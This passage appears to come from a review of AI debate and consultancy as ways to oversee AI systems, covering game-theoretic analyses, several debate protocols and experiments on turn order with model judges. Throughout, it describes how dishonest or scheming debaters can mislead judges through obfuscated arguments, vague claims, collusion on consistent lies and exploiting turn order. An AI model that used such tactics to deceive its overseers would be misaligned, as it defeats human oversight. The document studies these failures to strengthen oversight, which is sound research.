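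Khan therefore regards the cases where truth is more convincing in consultancy as the easy ones, in which almost any protocol works. In the difficult cases, where the falsehood is at least as convincing, assigned consultancy does better, because a scheming consultant free to choose its side would use that freedom against the judge at every opportunity.

Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, largely because the interaction between arguments often matters, and that he may have overstated its advantage over assigned consultancy. He still thought that when and on which tasks this starts to matter is an empirical question, and that developers should be able to recognise the kinds of questions on which their judges have no signal. But a judge convinced by a false proof does not usually know that anything is wrong, so developers would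 need a set of similar questions with known answers to identify such questions in advance.

 

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures what an AI gains by arguing for the truth under each protocol. Its "agent score difference" is the reward for defending the true answer minus the reward for defending the false one. With logarithmic scores, if the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29.

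In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, using a scoring rule with a maximum of 2, they found a difference of about 1.4 for debate and only 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. The difference was 1.23 for a single argument with no questions from the judge, so they suspect that the questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead. The results support Khan's claim that the protocol matters. All the differences are positive, so arguing for the truth scored higher on average even in consultancy, as Roger's argument requires, although the falsehood may have scored higher on individual questions. The experiment used prompted models and a single judge model, GPT-4o mini.

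### The dispute over the 50/50 baseline

Roger also wanted open consultancy to replace assigned consultancy as the standard comparison for debate. Michael agreed that he wouldn't use assigned consultancy to answer real questions, but defended it for measurement. Debate and assigned consultancy both start at 50%, so a judge can't do better than that just by deferring to the AI. Any accuracy above 50% has to come from the judge's own knowledge or from the protocol. The shared baseline also makes the accuracies directly comparable and may help human judges stay calibrated.

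Michael added that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. The reward for winning would train the model to pick the answer most likely to win and then defend it against the next most likely one. Roger said he had not really considered debate as a reward signal, and agreed that using it this way would bring the benefits of open consultancy. He accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. But he said researchers asking how best to use an untrusted expert should instead compare debate with its strongest alternative.

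Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that beating assigned consultancy only means that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. But results for open consultancy depend heavily on how current models choose sides, and future models may choose differently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses open consultancy as its main baseline because open consultancy has no critic but is not weakened by forcing the consultant to argue for false answers.

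### When both debaters choose

In a fully open debate, each debater must consider what the other will choose. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) treats this choice as a separate game. Both debaters pick an answer at the same time and then argue in turn. If they know what result each pair of answers would produce under perfect argument, one debater is in effect picking a row in a table of results and the other a column.

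Suppose there are two answers, the truth beats the falsehood with probability p, and debaters who agree each win half the time. Alice's chance of winning is then:

| | Bob chooses truth | Bob chooses falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses truth | ½ | p |
| Alice chooses falsehood | 1 − p | ½ |

By choosing the truth instead of the falsehood, Alice gains ½ − (1 − p) if Bob chooses the truth and p − ½ if he chooses the falsehood. These amounts are equal, so she doesn't have to guess what Bob will do. Both debaters choose the truth when p is above ½ and the falsehood when p is below ½.

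A developer who looked only at win rates could not tell these outcomes apart, because in both cases the debaters agree and each wins half the time. Debates with assigned sides on questions with known answers would reveal the difference, because the honest side's win rate there is p.

The result depends on the reward for agreement. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both agents for apparent honesty, because they could then collude on consistent lies. In the table, if p = 0.6 and each debater gets 0.7 for agreeing, two debaters who both choose the falsehood have no reason to change, because one who switched to the truth would get only 0.6. If the reward for agreement is only 0.3, a debater whose opponent tells the truth does better by lying, which earns 0.4. Telling the truth is the better choice whatever the opponent does only if the reward for agreement is between 1 − p and p, and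 that range is narrow when p is close to ½.

Turn order can also upset the result. Suppose the truth wins 35% of the time when its defender speaks first and 70% when its defender speaks second, and that each debater still wins half the time when they choose the same answer. If Alice knows that she will speak first, she wants to match Bob's answer, while Bob wants to differ from hers. No pair of fixed choices is stable, and in equilibrium Alice picks the truth 57% of the time and Bob 43%. If they choose before a coin toss decides who speaks first, only the truth's average win rate matters. That average is 52.5%, so both choose the truth. Kovařík and Carey randomise the order of argument in their analysis for the related reason that it makes the choice of answers symmetric.

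They also show that debaters aim for what the judge will end up believing, which need not be the truth. In their "feature debates", each argument reveals one fact, the judge updates correctly, and a debater earns more the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. If one debater alone can reveal all the facts the answer depends on, both do best by giving the true answer. If not, a different answer may earn them more. Suppose the question is whether three hidden coins show an odd number of heads, and each debater may reveal one coin. After seeing two coins, the judge still puts the probability at 50%, so "50%" is the best answer for both debaters even though they can see all three coins.

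### When one debater has to dissent

Because the antagonist in an open debate must oppose the protagonist's choice, the protagonist wins with probability p if it chooses the truth and 1 − p if it chooses the falsehood. Being honest therefore raises its chance of winning by 2p − 1. This is twice the gain in the fully open game, and both gains change sign at p = ½.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
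| Assigned debate: verdict correct | 60% | 40% |
| Open debate: protagonist's choice | Truth | Falsehood |
| Open debate: verdict correct | 60% | 40% |
| Fully open debate: both debaters' choice | Truth | Falsehood |
| Fully open debate: agreed answer correct | 100% | 0% |

With guaranteed dissent, the judge hears a case for the truth even when the protagonist has chosen the falsehood. At p = 0.4 this corrects 40% of the verdicts, and a more careful judge could go back to the transcript and find the argument for the truth. But at p = 0.6 the antagonist always argues for the falsehood and wins 40% of the time. Irving and colleagues wanted their game to avoid this kind of reward for lying.

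An antagonist's dissent does not protect a developer who uses only the protagonist's answer after training. If p is below ½, the protagonist learns in training to choose the falsehood, with or without an antagonist. An antagonist prevents this only if its arguments raise p above ½, as Khan expects an opponent to do.

Roger notes that even with an opponent, debaters might avoid giving good arguments during training, and that training can only reinforce successful behaviour that a model has already tried. He counts this as a weakness of both open consultancy and debate.

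### How far the judge should trust the choice

A judge starts from even odds when sides are assigned at random, but a protagonist's choice of side is evidence about which answer is correct. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2024), the protagonist chose the correct answer on 84% of text questions without a source article and 71% of questions with images.

An accuracy of 84% corresponds to odds of 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1, in favour of the protagonist's answer. Suppose the antagonist then makes an objection that is three times as likely when the protagonist is wrong as when it is right. The odds fall to 5.25/3 = 1.75 to 1, so the protagonist still has a 64% chance of being right, and the judge should side with it. If the accuracy is 71%, the odds fall from 2.45 to 1 to 0.82 to 1, which gives the protagonist a 45% chance, and the judge should side with the antagonist. In an assigned debate,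 where the odds start even, the same objection would give the debater who made it a 75% chance of being right.

To see the effect on accuracy, suppose such objections come up in 60% of debates where the protagonist is wrong and 20% of those where it is right. A judge who overturns the choice whenever one appears will correct some errors and introduce others:

| Protagonist right | Right choices overturned, per 100 | Wrong choices overturned, per 100 | Accuracy if the judge overturns | Accuracy if the judge always defers |
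|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16.8 | 9.6 | 76.8% | 84% |
| 71% | 14.2 | 17.4 | 74.2% | 71% |

These figures assume that the objections are equally informative on both sets of questions. They may be less informative on hard questions, where a protagonist is more likely to be wrong.

When the model is right 84% of the time, a judge who cares only about accuracy should ignore these objections and always defer to it. But always deferring gives the protagonist the same reward for right and wrong answers, so training can't favor the right ones. The model's accuracy stays at 84% at best, and nothing corrects it if it falls. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses its side freely and the judge always believes it. With today's mostly truthful models, OpenTrust would score higher than any protocol with a weak judge, yet it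 would provide no oversight.

The judge that overturns choices is less accurate, at 84%, but more useful for training. It upholds 80% of right choices and 40% of wrong ones, so choosing correctly raises the protagonist's chance of being upheld by 40 percentage points.

Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict helps, but the benefit shrinks as the protagonist becomes more accurate if the judge takes that accuracy into account. In the same example, a judge who starts at 84% and updates correctly gives right choices an average score 0.11 higher than wrong ones. If the protagonist improves to 99% and the judge adjusts for this, the difference falls to 0.01. If the judge instead starts from even odds every time, the difference stays at 0.17.

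Roger proposes this last arrangement, in which the judge should score each argument as if the AI's side had been assigned at random, and should not treat the AI's choice as evidence. To train such a judge, he suggests taking similar questions with known answers, training an AI to argue for random sides, and training the judge alongside it to tell which arguments are correct. Michael anticipated the same problem of judges deferring too early, and suggested focusing supervision on cases where the model errs, which would push the starting odds back towards even.

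## Protocols that give the two debaters different roles

The antagonist in an open debate has to oppose the protagonist even when the protagonist is right, so it can earn rewards by misleading the judge. Several protocols give the second debater, Bob, a different job. The first debater, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims. Bob looks for a weak point or estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and he is free to agree with her. The judge checks only one small piece of the argument, so it matters a lot who picks that piece and what each debater has committed to by then.

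| Protocol | Who commits first | Who picks the piece to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate with cross-examination | Both, simultaneously | Left open; the dishonest debater in the first trials |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Alice, to every step | Bob |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice to her claims, then Bob to his probabilities | Alice |
| Sensitivity-limited debate | Alice, to her claims and their answers | Chance, with odds that Bob calculates |

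### Recursive debate and cross-examination

The first of these protocols came out of trials with people. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had pairs of people debate short but confusing physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The target, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe it in *Writeup*, was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges took about an hour over them.

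Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and asked new ones to steer the debate away from their weak points. They also did well when they got to frame the problem, because the honest debater was then reduced to attacking a misleading framework. The team worried about first- and last-mover advantages too. It therefore had both debaters write simultaneously, present a case of their own and attack the other's. A round went as follows:

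1. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections it has received.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, with one debater defending the original claim and the other defending the objection.

This procedure, called recursive debate, stops at a fixed depth or when no objection is in dispute, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. The team had not settled who should choose the objection in step 4, so it let the dishonest debater choose because that was the more demanding test. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, team member Beth Barnes described one debater as having a tree of claims in its head and the other as searching the tree for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can trust the whole tree.

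Dishonest debaters responded by being vague. In one example, a debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater supports this by claiming that there are five up to 10, and supports that by claiming that there are two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the last claim is true, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the total adds up, but the last claim is false. A debater who can wait to see which part is attacked will pick whichever meaning is convenient.

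Cross-examination stops a debater from waiting to define an ambiguous word until it knows which meaning helps its case. The honest debater questions a copy of its opponent, restored to the point just after the opponent wrote the claim. The copy hasn't seen the later moves, so it must say what a word like "between" means without knowing which part of the argument its answer will have to support. The questioner can ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes, including one that contradicts what the opponent said later. Cross-examination hides more than simultaneous speeches do, because the copy sees nothing that came after the claim, while a debater in simultaneous speeches is only kept from seeing what the other side is writing in the current round.

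An AI developer can create such a copy by deleting the later messages from the model's context. For human debaters, the team proposed using pairs of partners, one of whom leaves the room, but had not tried this. If debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose yes answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. The evidence that cross-examination helps in practice is informal. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes the physics debates as small-scale experiments on tricky questions.

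### Obfuscated arguments

Even the improved rules failed against what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call an obfuscated argument. This is a long false argument in which both debaters know that something is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step. The rules failed because recursive debate relies on the honest debater to point out that step.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice, though quick tests can show that it has factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can split the claim in two: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater has no practical way to tell reliably which one to attack, since that ability would let them factor the number. The same problem recurs each time the dishonest debater splits a range again, and almost every range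 the judge might check contains no factors.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. But for every physics question they studied, they could build arguments that were harder to recognise. The method is to pick a related claim that is probably true if the chosen answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, treat it as established, and repeat. If the answer is wrong, ten independent claims of this kind have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true, even though no single claim stands out as false.

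The judge has no good rule for these cases. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody can show a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. But if the judge rejects any argument that the other debater insists has a flaw somewhere, long true arguments lose. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either when flaws are rare. If one step in 10,000 is bad, a hundred random checks find it about 1% of the time, though they would almost certainly find a bad step if a tenth of the steps were bad.

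Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols each rely on one of these conditions.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires an argument short enough to write out in full. One debater, Alice, first writes every step of her reasoning. The other, Bob, reads it and either accepts it or points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

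Because Alice commits to every step before Bob speaks, she can't change her argument to avoid his criticism. She also can't hide a hard problem inside a claim that she never expands, so Bob can find any error by checking the steps one by one. But if Bob had to name a step while Alice was still writing, he would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single error among 1,000 steps.

The name refers to efficiency for both the honest debater and the human judge. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is. This version relies on cross-examination and a judge who can look up single steps. In a version without cross-examination, Alice states the midpoint of the computation and Bob chooses which half to examine, much as in the prime-counting debate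 of Irving and colleagues.

People may disagree about whether a step is correct, so the paper also covers uncertain judgments. In its example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because she estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the organizer asks human raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw. The number of ratings depends on K, which measures how much the final result can change when individual judgments change. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

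This protocol blocks obfuscation only when Alice can write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a human can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. An expert who recognises the answer from experience may have no complete argument to offer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of such a transcript the judge has to read. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. They call this exchange "cross-examination", although neither debater questions an earlier copy of the other. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to learn which gate Bob means and three to check it. More generally,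 they show that for any question in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. Letting the other debater start changes the count by at most one bit.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error if there is one. It therefore shows how little the judge has to read, but does not help solve the obfuscation problem. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

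### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to recursion but changes Bob's task. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong.

Before the first round, Alice answers yes or no and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

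1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. A random draw from Bob's probabilities provisionally marks each sub-claim true or false, and Alice gains or loses points depending on whether she called the direction of his error correctly.
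4. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round, which starts from Bob's probability for it.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. Alice's reward in round k, counting down to 0, is

rₖ = rᵏ · c · (M − p)

where c is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". M is 1 if the sub-claims as drawn make the claim true and 0 otherwise, and p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim. The factor r is less than 1, so later rounds count for more. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

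### A worked example with a ferry

Suppose the question is whether a passenger can still get to the island this evening. Alice says yes and gives two sub-claims that must both be true: a boat is still running, and it takes passengers without a booking. With r = ½ and one round before the human check, Alice gets ¼ at the start if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The weight is ½ in the first round and 1 in the final check.

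Suppose Alice is right, and Bob starts at 60%. Her average opening reward is ¼ × 0.6 = 0.15. She says 60% is too low and presents the sub-claims. Bob gives them 90% and 70% and treats them as independent, so he puts the chance that both are true at 63%. On average this earns her ½ × (0.63 − 0.60) = 0.015. She picks the booking claim and says 70% is too low. The judge finds the claim true, and she receives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Her total is 0.465, compared with 0.25 if Bob had said 100% throughout, so Bob loses 0.215 through his unjustified doubts.

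Now suppose that exactly one of the sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Alice still says yes. Bob gives the main claim 0% and each sub-claim 50%, adding that exactly one of them is true. The draw can never make both true, so Alice earns nothing in the first round. Whichever sub-claim she picks, saying "too low" is equally likely to gain or lose her 0.5, so her average total is 0. Answering no would have earned her 0.25.

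| Truth of the claim | Alice's answer | Bob's estimates | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 100% throughout | 0.25 |
| True | Yes | 60%, then 90% and 70% | 0.465 |
| True | Yes | 0%, then 50% each, exactly one true | 0.5 |
| False, flaw hidden | Yes | 0%, then 50% each, exactly one true | 0 |
| False, flaw hidden | No | 0%, then 50% each, exactly one true | 0.25 |

Ordinary recursive debate failed on the pair of cases in the third and fourth rows. In both, Alice presents an argument and Bob says that it contains a flaw he can't locate. If the argument is sound and Alice knows it, she can pick either sub-claim and gain from Bob's 50%. If it is obfuscated, she doesn't know which one to pick.

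Bob needs to state how the sub-claims depend on each other. If they were independent, his two 50% estimates would imply a 25% chance that both are true, which contradicts his 0% for the main claim. Alice could say that 0% was too low and collect ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 without knowing anything about ferries.

### Why the order of commitment matters

Alice has to state the direction of Bob's error before she sees his new estimates. Even a careful forecaster's estimates go up and down as the question is broken into parts, so if Alice could wait, she would name the direction his estimate had moved and collect a reward every time.

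The order of steps 2 to 4 makes Bob estimate all the sub-claims before Alice picks one. Otherwise, a dishonest Bob could give an accurate estimate for the one she picked and doubt the others instead. Alice has to find an error in Bob's estimates, so she can't win with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

The proof also depends on which debater settles on a strategy first. It fixes Alice's strategy and then constructs a Bob who can consult it, so he can use whatever she knows about where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the result as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. They recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice during training. Ordinary debate training, in which both sides improve at the same pace, doesn't match the proof's assumption that Alice commits first.

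### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee for honest provers has two main conditions. On nearly all questions, Alice must be able to answer the question and every sub-claim that might come up, and her argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, for some fixed number ρ, the chance of error on the main claim is at most ρε whenever the chance of error on each sub-claim is at most ε. In the ferry example ρ = 2, because the chance that at least one of two claims is wrong can't exceed the sum of their individual chances. The protocol sets r = 1/ρ.

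With d levels of sub-claims, an honest Alice then earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument.

An honest Alice can still lose with one. Suppose a claim needs 100 sub-claims to be true, and all of them are. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% probability of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, she gains only 0.01. If the organizer sets ρ = 4 and there is one level of sub-claims, she could have earned 1/16, or about 0.06, against a truthful Bob. Long mathematical proofs have this all-or-nothing structure, and the paper suggests handling them separately with machine-checked proofs.

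The theorem is also much less practical than the protocol's simple steps suggest. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure used to construct him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims per round, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers only average rewards, so it allows wrong outcomes on individual questions. Three additional authors found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem and fixed it in a July 2026 revision.

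### Letting chance pick the sub-claim

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems from a simpler game. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how easily errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion is too fragile, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob draws a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on how the conclusion follows from the sub-claims. The debate continues on that sub-claim in the same way, until a person checks the last one.

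For example, suppose Alice argues that most published papers support a statistical assumption by claiming that two thirds of them do. If her conclusion is false, she must have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she cited. Bob then has at least a 25% chance of finding a miscounted paper by picking one of her citations at random, even if he has no idea which are wrong. If she had instead cited 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can therefore reject that argument as too fragile.

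Alice must give all her answers before the draw, or she could save her false ones for papers that nobody will check. Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together. This addresses the obfuscation problem directly, because he doesn't have to find the flaw or even estimate where it might be.

If the protocol limits fragility to ρ at each of d levels, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 293 independent debates catch it at least 99% of the time. By comparison, if every claim rests on 99 others, a full search would cover 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the lowest level. On every question, honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does, so the guarantee no longer depends on Bob adapting to a fixed strategy from Alice.

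Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it has access only to people's judgments and not to how they reach them. Even when Bob is honest and can see the whole tree of claims, he and the judge need a number of human judgments proportional to ρᵈ. Changing the turn order can't get around this limit, and a true argument that depends on every one of its many steps still takes many human judgments to verify.

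*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols that reduce the judge's work without adding an opponent. A single prover convinces the judge that a computation relying on outside judgments is correct, so the question of who speaks first doesn't arise.

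## Experiments on turn order with model judges

Prover-estimator debate and similar protocols fix who speaks first because their proofs depend on the order. In an ordinary debate between two advocates, the organizer can choose, and three groups have tested both simultaneous and sequential speeches with AI models as debaters and judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats, while Carro and colleagues (2025) found a clear advantage for the debater who spoke second. These results may not conflict, because the experiments measured different things.

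### Judge accuracy on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, ran the largest comparison. They took 128 questions from each of nine existing question sets and made each question a choice between two answers. For three of the sets, the debaters read an article that the judge could not see, and a tool checked whether their quotations from it were genuine. Five sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no article, and the debaters and judge saw the same question. The ninth set used questions with images, which the judge could also see.

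Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each debater gave three speeches and could reason in private before each one.

Most of the experiments used simultaneous speeches. When the debaters had an article to quote from, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than when answering directly. On the five tasks without an article or images, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

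To test turn order, the researchers compared these simultaneous debates with sequential ones. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, and the researchers concluded that it did not matter that the second speaker had the last word.

The test could have missed a small difference. If judges are right about 70% of the time and the debates are independent, the difference in accuracy between two formats on 128 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Pooling the five tasks without articles or images reduces this to about 5 points. Debate barely changed accuracy on many of these tasks, so turn order was unlikely to change it much either.

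The comparison also left out the best-of-N sampling used in the main experiments, which chose among four versions of each speech. A second speaker who can choose among four rebuttals may make better use of having heard the opponent, so the result is weak evidence about debaters optimized to win.

### Scores on school mathematics

The small mathematics test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also compared the formats. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and the two Claude models debated both with and without a calculator, which the judge did not have. The scores below are agent score differences, the extra reward for defending the true answer:

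| | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Simultaneous | 1.383 | 1.423 |

In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, this scoring rule gives 4p − 2, where p is the average probability the judge assigns to the true answer. The two simultaneous scores correspond to p of about 85% and 86%. The largest gap between the formats, 0.057 at four turns, is a difference of roughly 1.4 percentage points in p. The researchers report no significant effect of timing or the number of turns.

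They suggest that the problems may have been too simple to need more turns. The judge's score without debate was already 1.235, equivalent to a probability of about 81%, so neither format could add much.

This measure would also hide most of a second-speaker advantage. A debater who benefits from speaking second benefits whether it defends the true answer or the false one, so subtracting one reward from the other removes most of the effect. The scores show that timing made little difference to how much the judge favoured the truth, but not whether the judge favoured the second speaker.

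### Second speakers on moral dilemmas

Carro and colleagues (2025) measured win rates on subjective questions. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a student should search the internet for answers during an online exam. They asked four models for their own views, rephrased the questions, and dropped any on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145.

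The four models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They debated each other in all six pairings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words. Each pair debated every question twice in each format. In the simultaneous format, the models swapped sides for the second debate, and the judge read each debate in two orders. In the sequential format, a different model opened each time, and there were 290 debates per pairing.

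If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290, and would win more than 162 only about 2% of the time. In five of the six pairings, all but o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

The mismatch between those two models may be part of the reason, because o3 won 76% of their sequential debates. If speaking second multiplied a debater's odds of winning by 1.5 and speaking first divided them by 1.5, the second speaker would win 60% of debates between equal debaters. Between two models as unequal as these, the second speaker would win about 57%, which is harder to tell from an even split.

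The models' overall rankings changed little with the format, since each model opened half of its sequential debates. Carro and colleagues measure persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate. The rating of o3 was 111 in simultaneous debates and 108 in sequential ones. The format most affected GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose ratings imply that GPT-4o would beat Gemini in 58% of simultaneous debates but 49% of sequential ones.

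### Speaking first and defending the weaker side

The second speakers may also have won partly because they had the better side. The opening debater in each sequential debate chose its side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the models' own views. The models often chose the side the described judge would favor, but the real judge never received the description and was instructed to stay objective.

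In the exam example, an opener who expects the judge to have a relaxed view of cheating may choose to defend cheating. The second speaker then has to argue against it before a judge who probably agrees with the opener. Repeating the debate with the other model opening doesn't correct for this if that model also chooses to defend cheating. Each model will have opened once and argued both sides, but the case for cheating will have come first both times.

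The judge's verdicts depended heavily on the side. Across the 12 sequential debates on each question, it chose its more frequent answer 86% of the time on average. Suppose that order has no effect at all, and that the opener defends the judge's less favoured side in 60% of debates. The second speaker then wins

0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 ≈ 57%

of the time, or about 166 debates out of 290. That would count as a significant second-speaker advantage, even though it came entirely from the choice of side.

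This calculation doesn't show that the real advantage arose this way, and the 60% is an assumption. If openers had mostly chosen the side that the judge favoured, the win counts would understate the effect of order. Four debates per question for each pair of models would separate the two explanations, with each model defending each side once as the opener and once as the second speaker.

### How order can decide debates without changing accuracy

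Even if the second-speaker advantage is real, it need not contradict the finding that timing leaves accuracy unchanged. Let a₁ be the judge's accuracy when the debater with the correct answer speaks first, and a₂ its accuracy when that debater speaks second. If each happens half the time, then

judge accuracy = ½(a₁ + a₂)

second speaker's win rate = ½ + ½(a₂ − a₁)

Judge accuracy depends on the sum of the two numbers and the second speaker's win rate on their difference:

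| Accuracy when truth speaks first | Accuracy when truth speaks second | Judge accuracy | Second speaker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

If simultaneous debate also gave 70%, an experimenter who compared only judge accuracy would find no difference between the formats in any row.

The accuracy gained when the truth speaks second need not equal the accuracy lost when it speaks first. For example, suppose the truth wins 70% of simultaneous debates, and that in sequential debates speaking second doubles a debater's odds of winning while speaking first halves them. Accuracy is then 82% when the truth speaks second and 54% when it speaks first, for an average of 68%. The second speaker wins 64% of debates, but accuracy falls by only 2 points, which a test the size of Kenton and colleagues' could not reliably detect.

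A bias of a given size affects results most when the two sides are closely matched. If the second speaker's odds are doubled, it wins 67% of debates on an evenly balanced question, but only 56% on a question where the truth would otherwise win 90% of the time. A bias that is hard to see on questions where one side has much better arguments may therefore show up on some dilemmas with no right answer.

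An order effect can matter to a developer even if average accuracy stays the same. In the second row of the table, a false answer wins 20% of debates when its defender speaks first and 40% when its defender speaks second. If each verdict served as a reward, a debater would be rewarded twice as often for defending the same false answer when it spoke second.

### An extra reply, the last word or a place in the transcript

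The second speaker in a sequential debate may benefit from the extra reply, the last word, and appearing below the opponent in the transcript. Each possible cause calls for a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Does it favour one side in simultaneous debate? | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| One more reply | No, both sides reply equally often | More rounds |
| Unanswered closing speech | No, neither closing speech gets an answer | A final reply for the first speaker |
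| Place in the transcript | Yes, if the judge sees only one order | Judging both orders |

Replies seem to have helped judges little in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they cut debates from three rounds to one, which leaves no replies in a simultaneous debate. One extra reply is therefore unlikely to affect average accuracy much. It could still affect who wins, because it helps only one side, whereas cutting rounds takes replies away from both.

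None of the three comparisons includes a sequential debate where the first speaker gets an extra speech at the end. Such a debate would show the effect of having the last word. The advantage should move to the first speaker if judges favour whoever speaks last, but mostly stay with the second speaker if they favour the debater who appears second throughout the transcript.

There is better evidence that a judge's preference can depend on an answer's position. Kenton and colleagues recorded how often each judge picked the first or second answer, with the correct answer equally likely to be in either position. Judges often preferred one position, more strongly in debate than under other protocols. Khan and colleagues had also found such preferences, for the first answer in some cases and the second in others. Positional bias can therefore help or hurt the second speaker, depending on the judge.

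In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's speeches appeared above Bob's in both formats, so position in the transcript can't easily explain a difference between the formats. Carro and colleagues (2025) instead compared the second speaker's wins with an even split, so any preference their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had for the lower speech counted towards the second-speaker advantage. Their simultaneous debates could help measure that preference, because the same judge read each one in both orders. But Carro and colleagues averaged the two verdicts to compare the models, which cancels the preference out.

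### Swapping the order of simultaneous speeches

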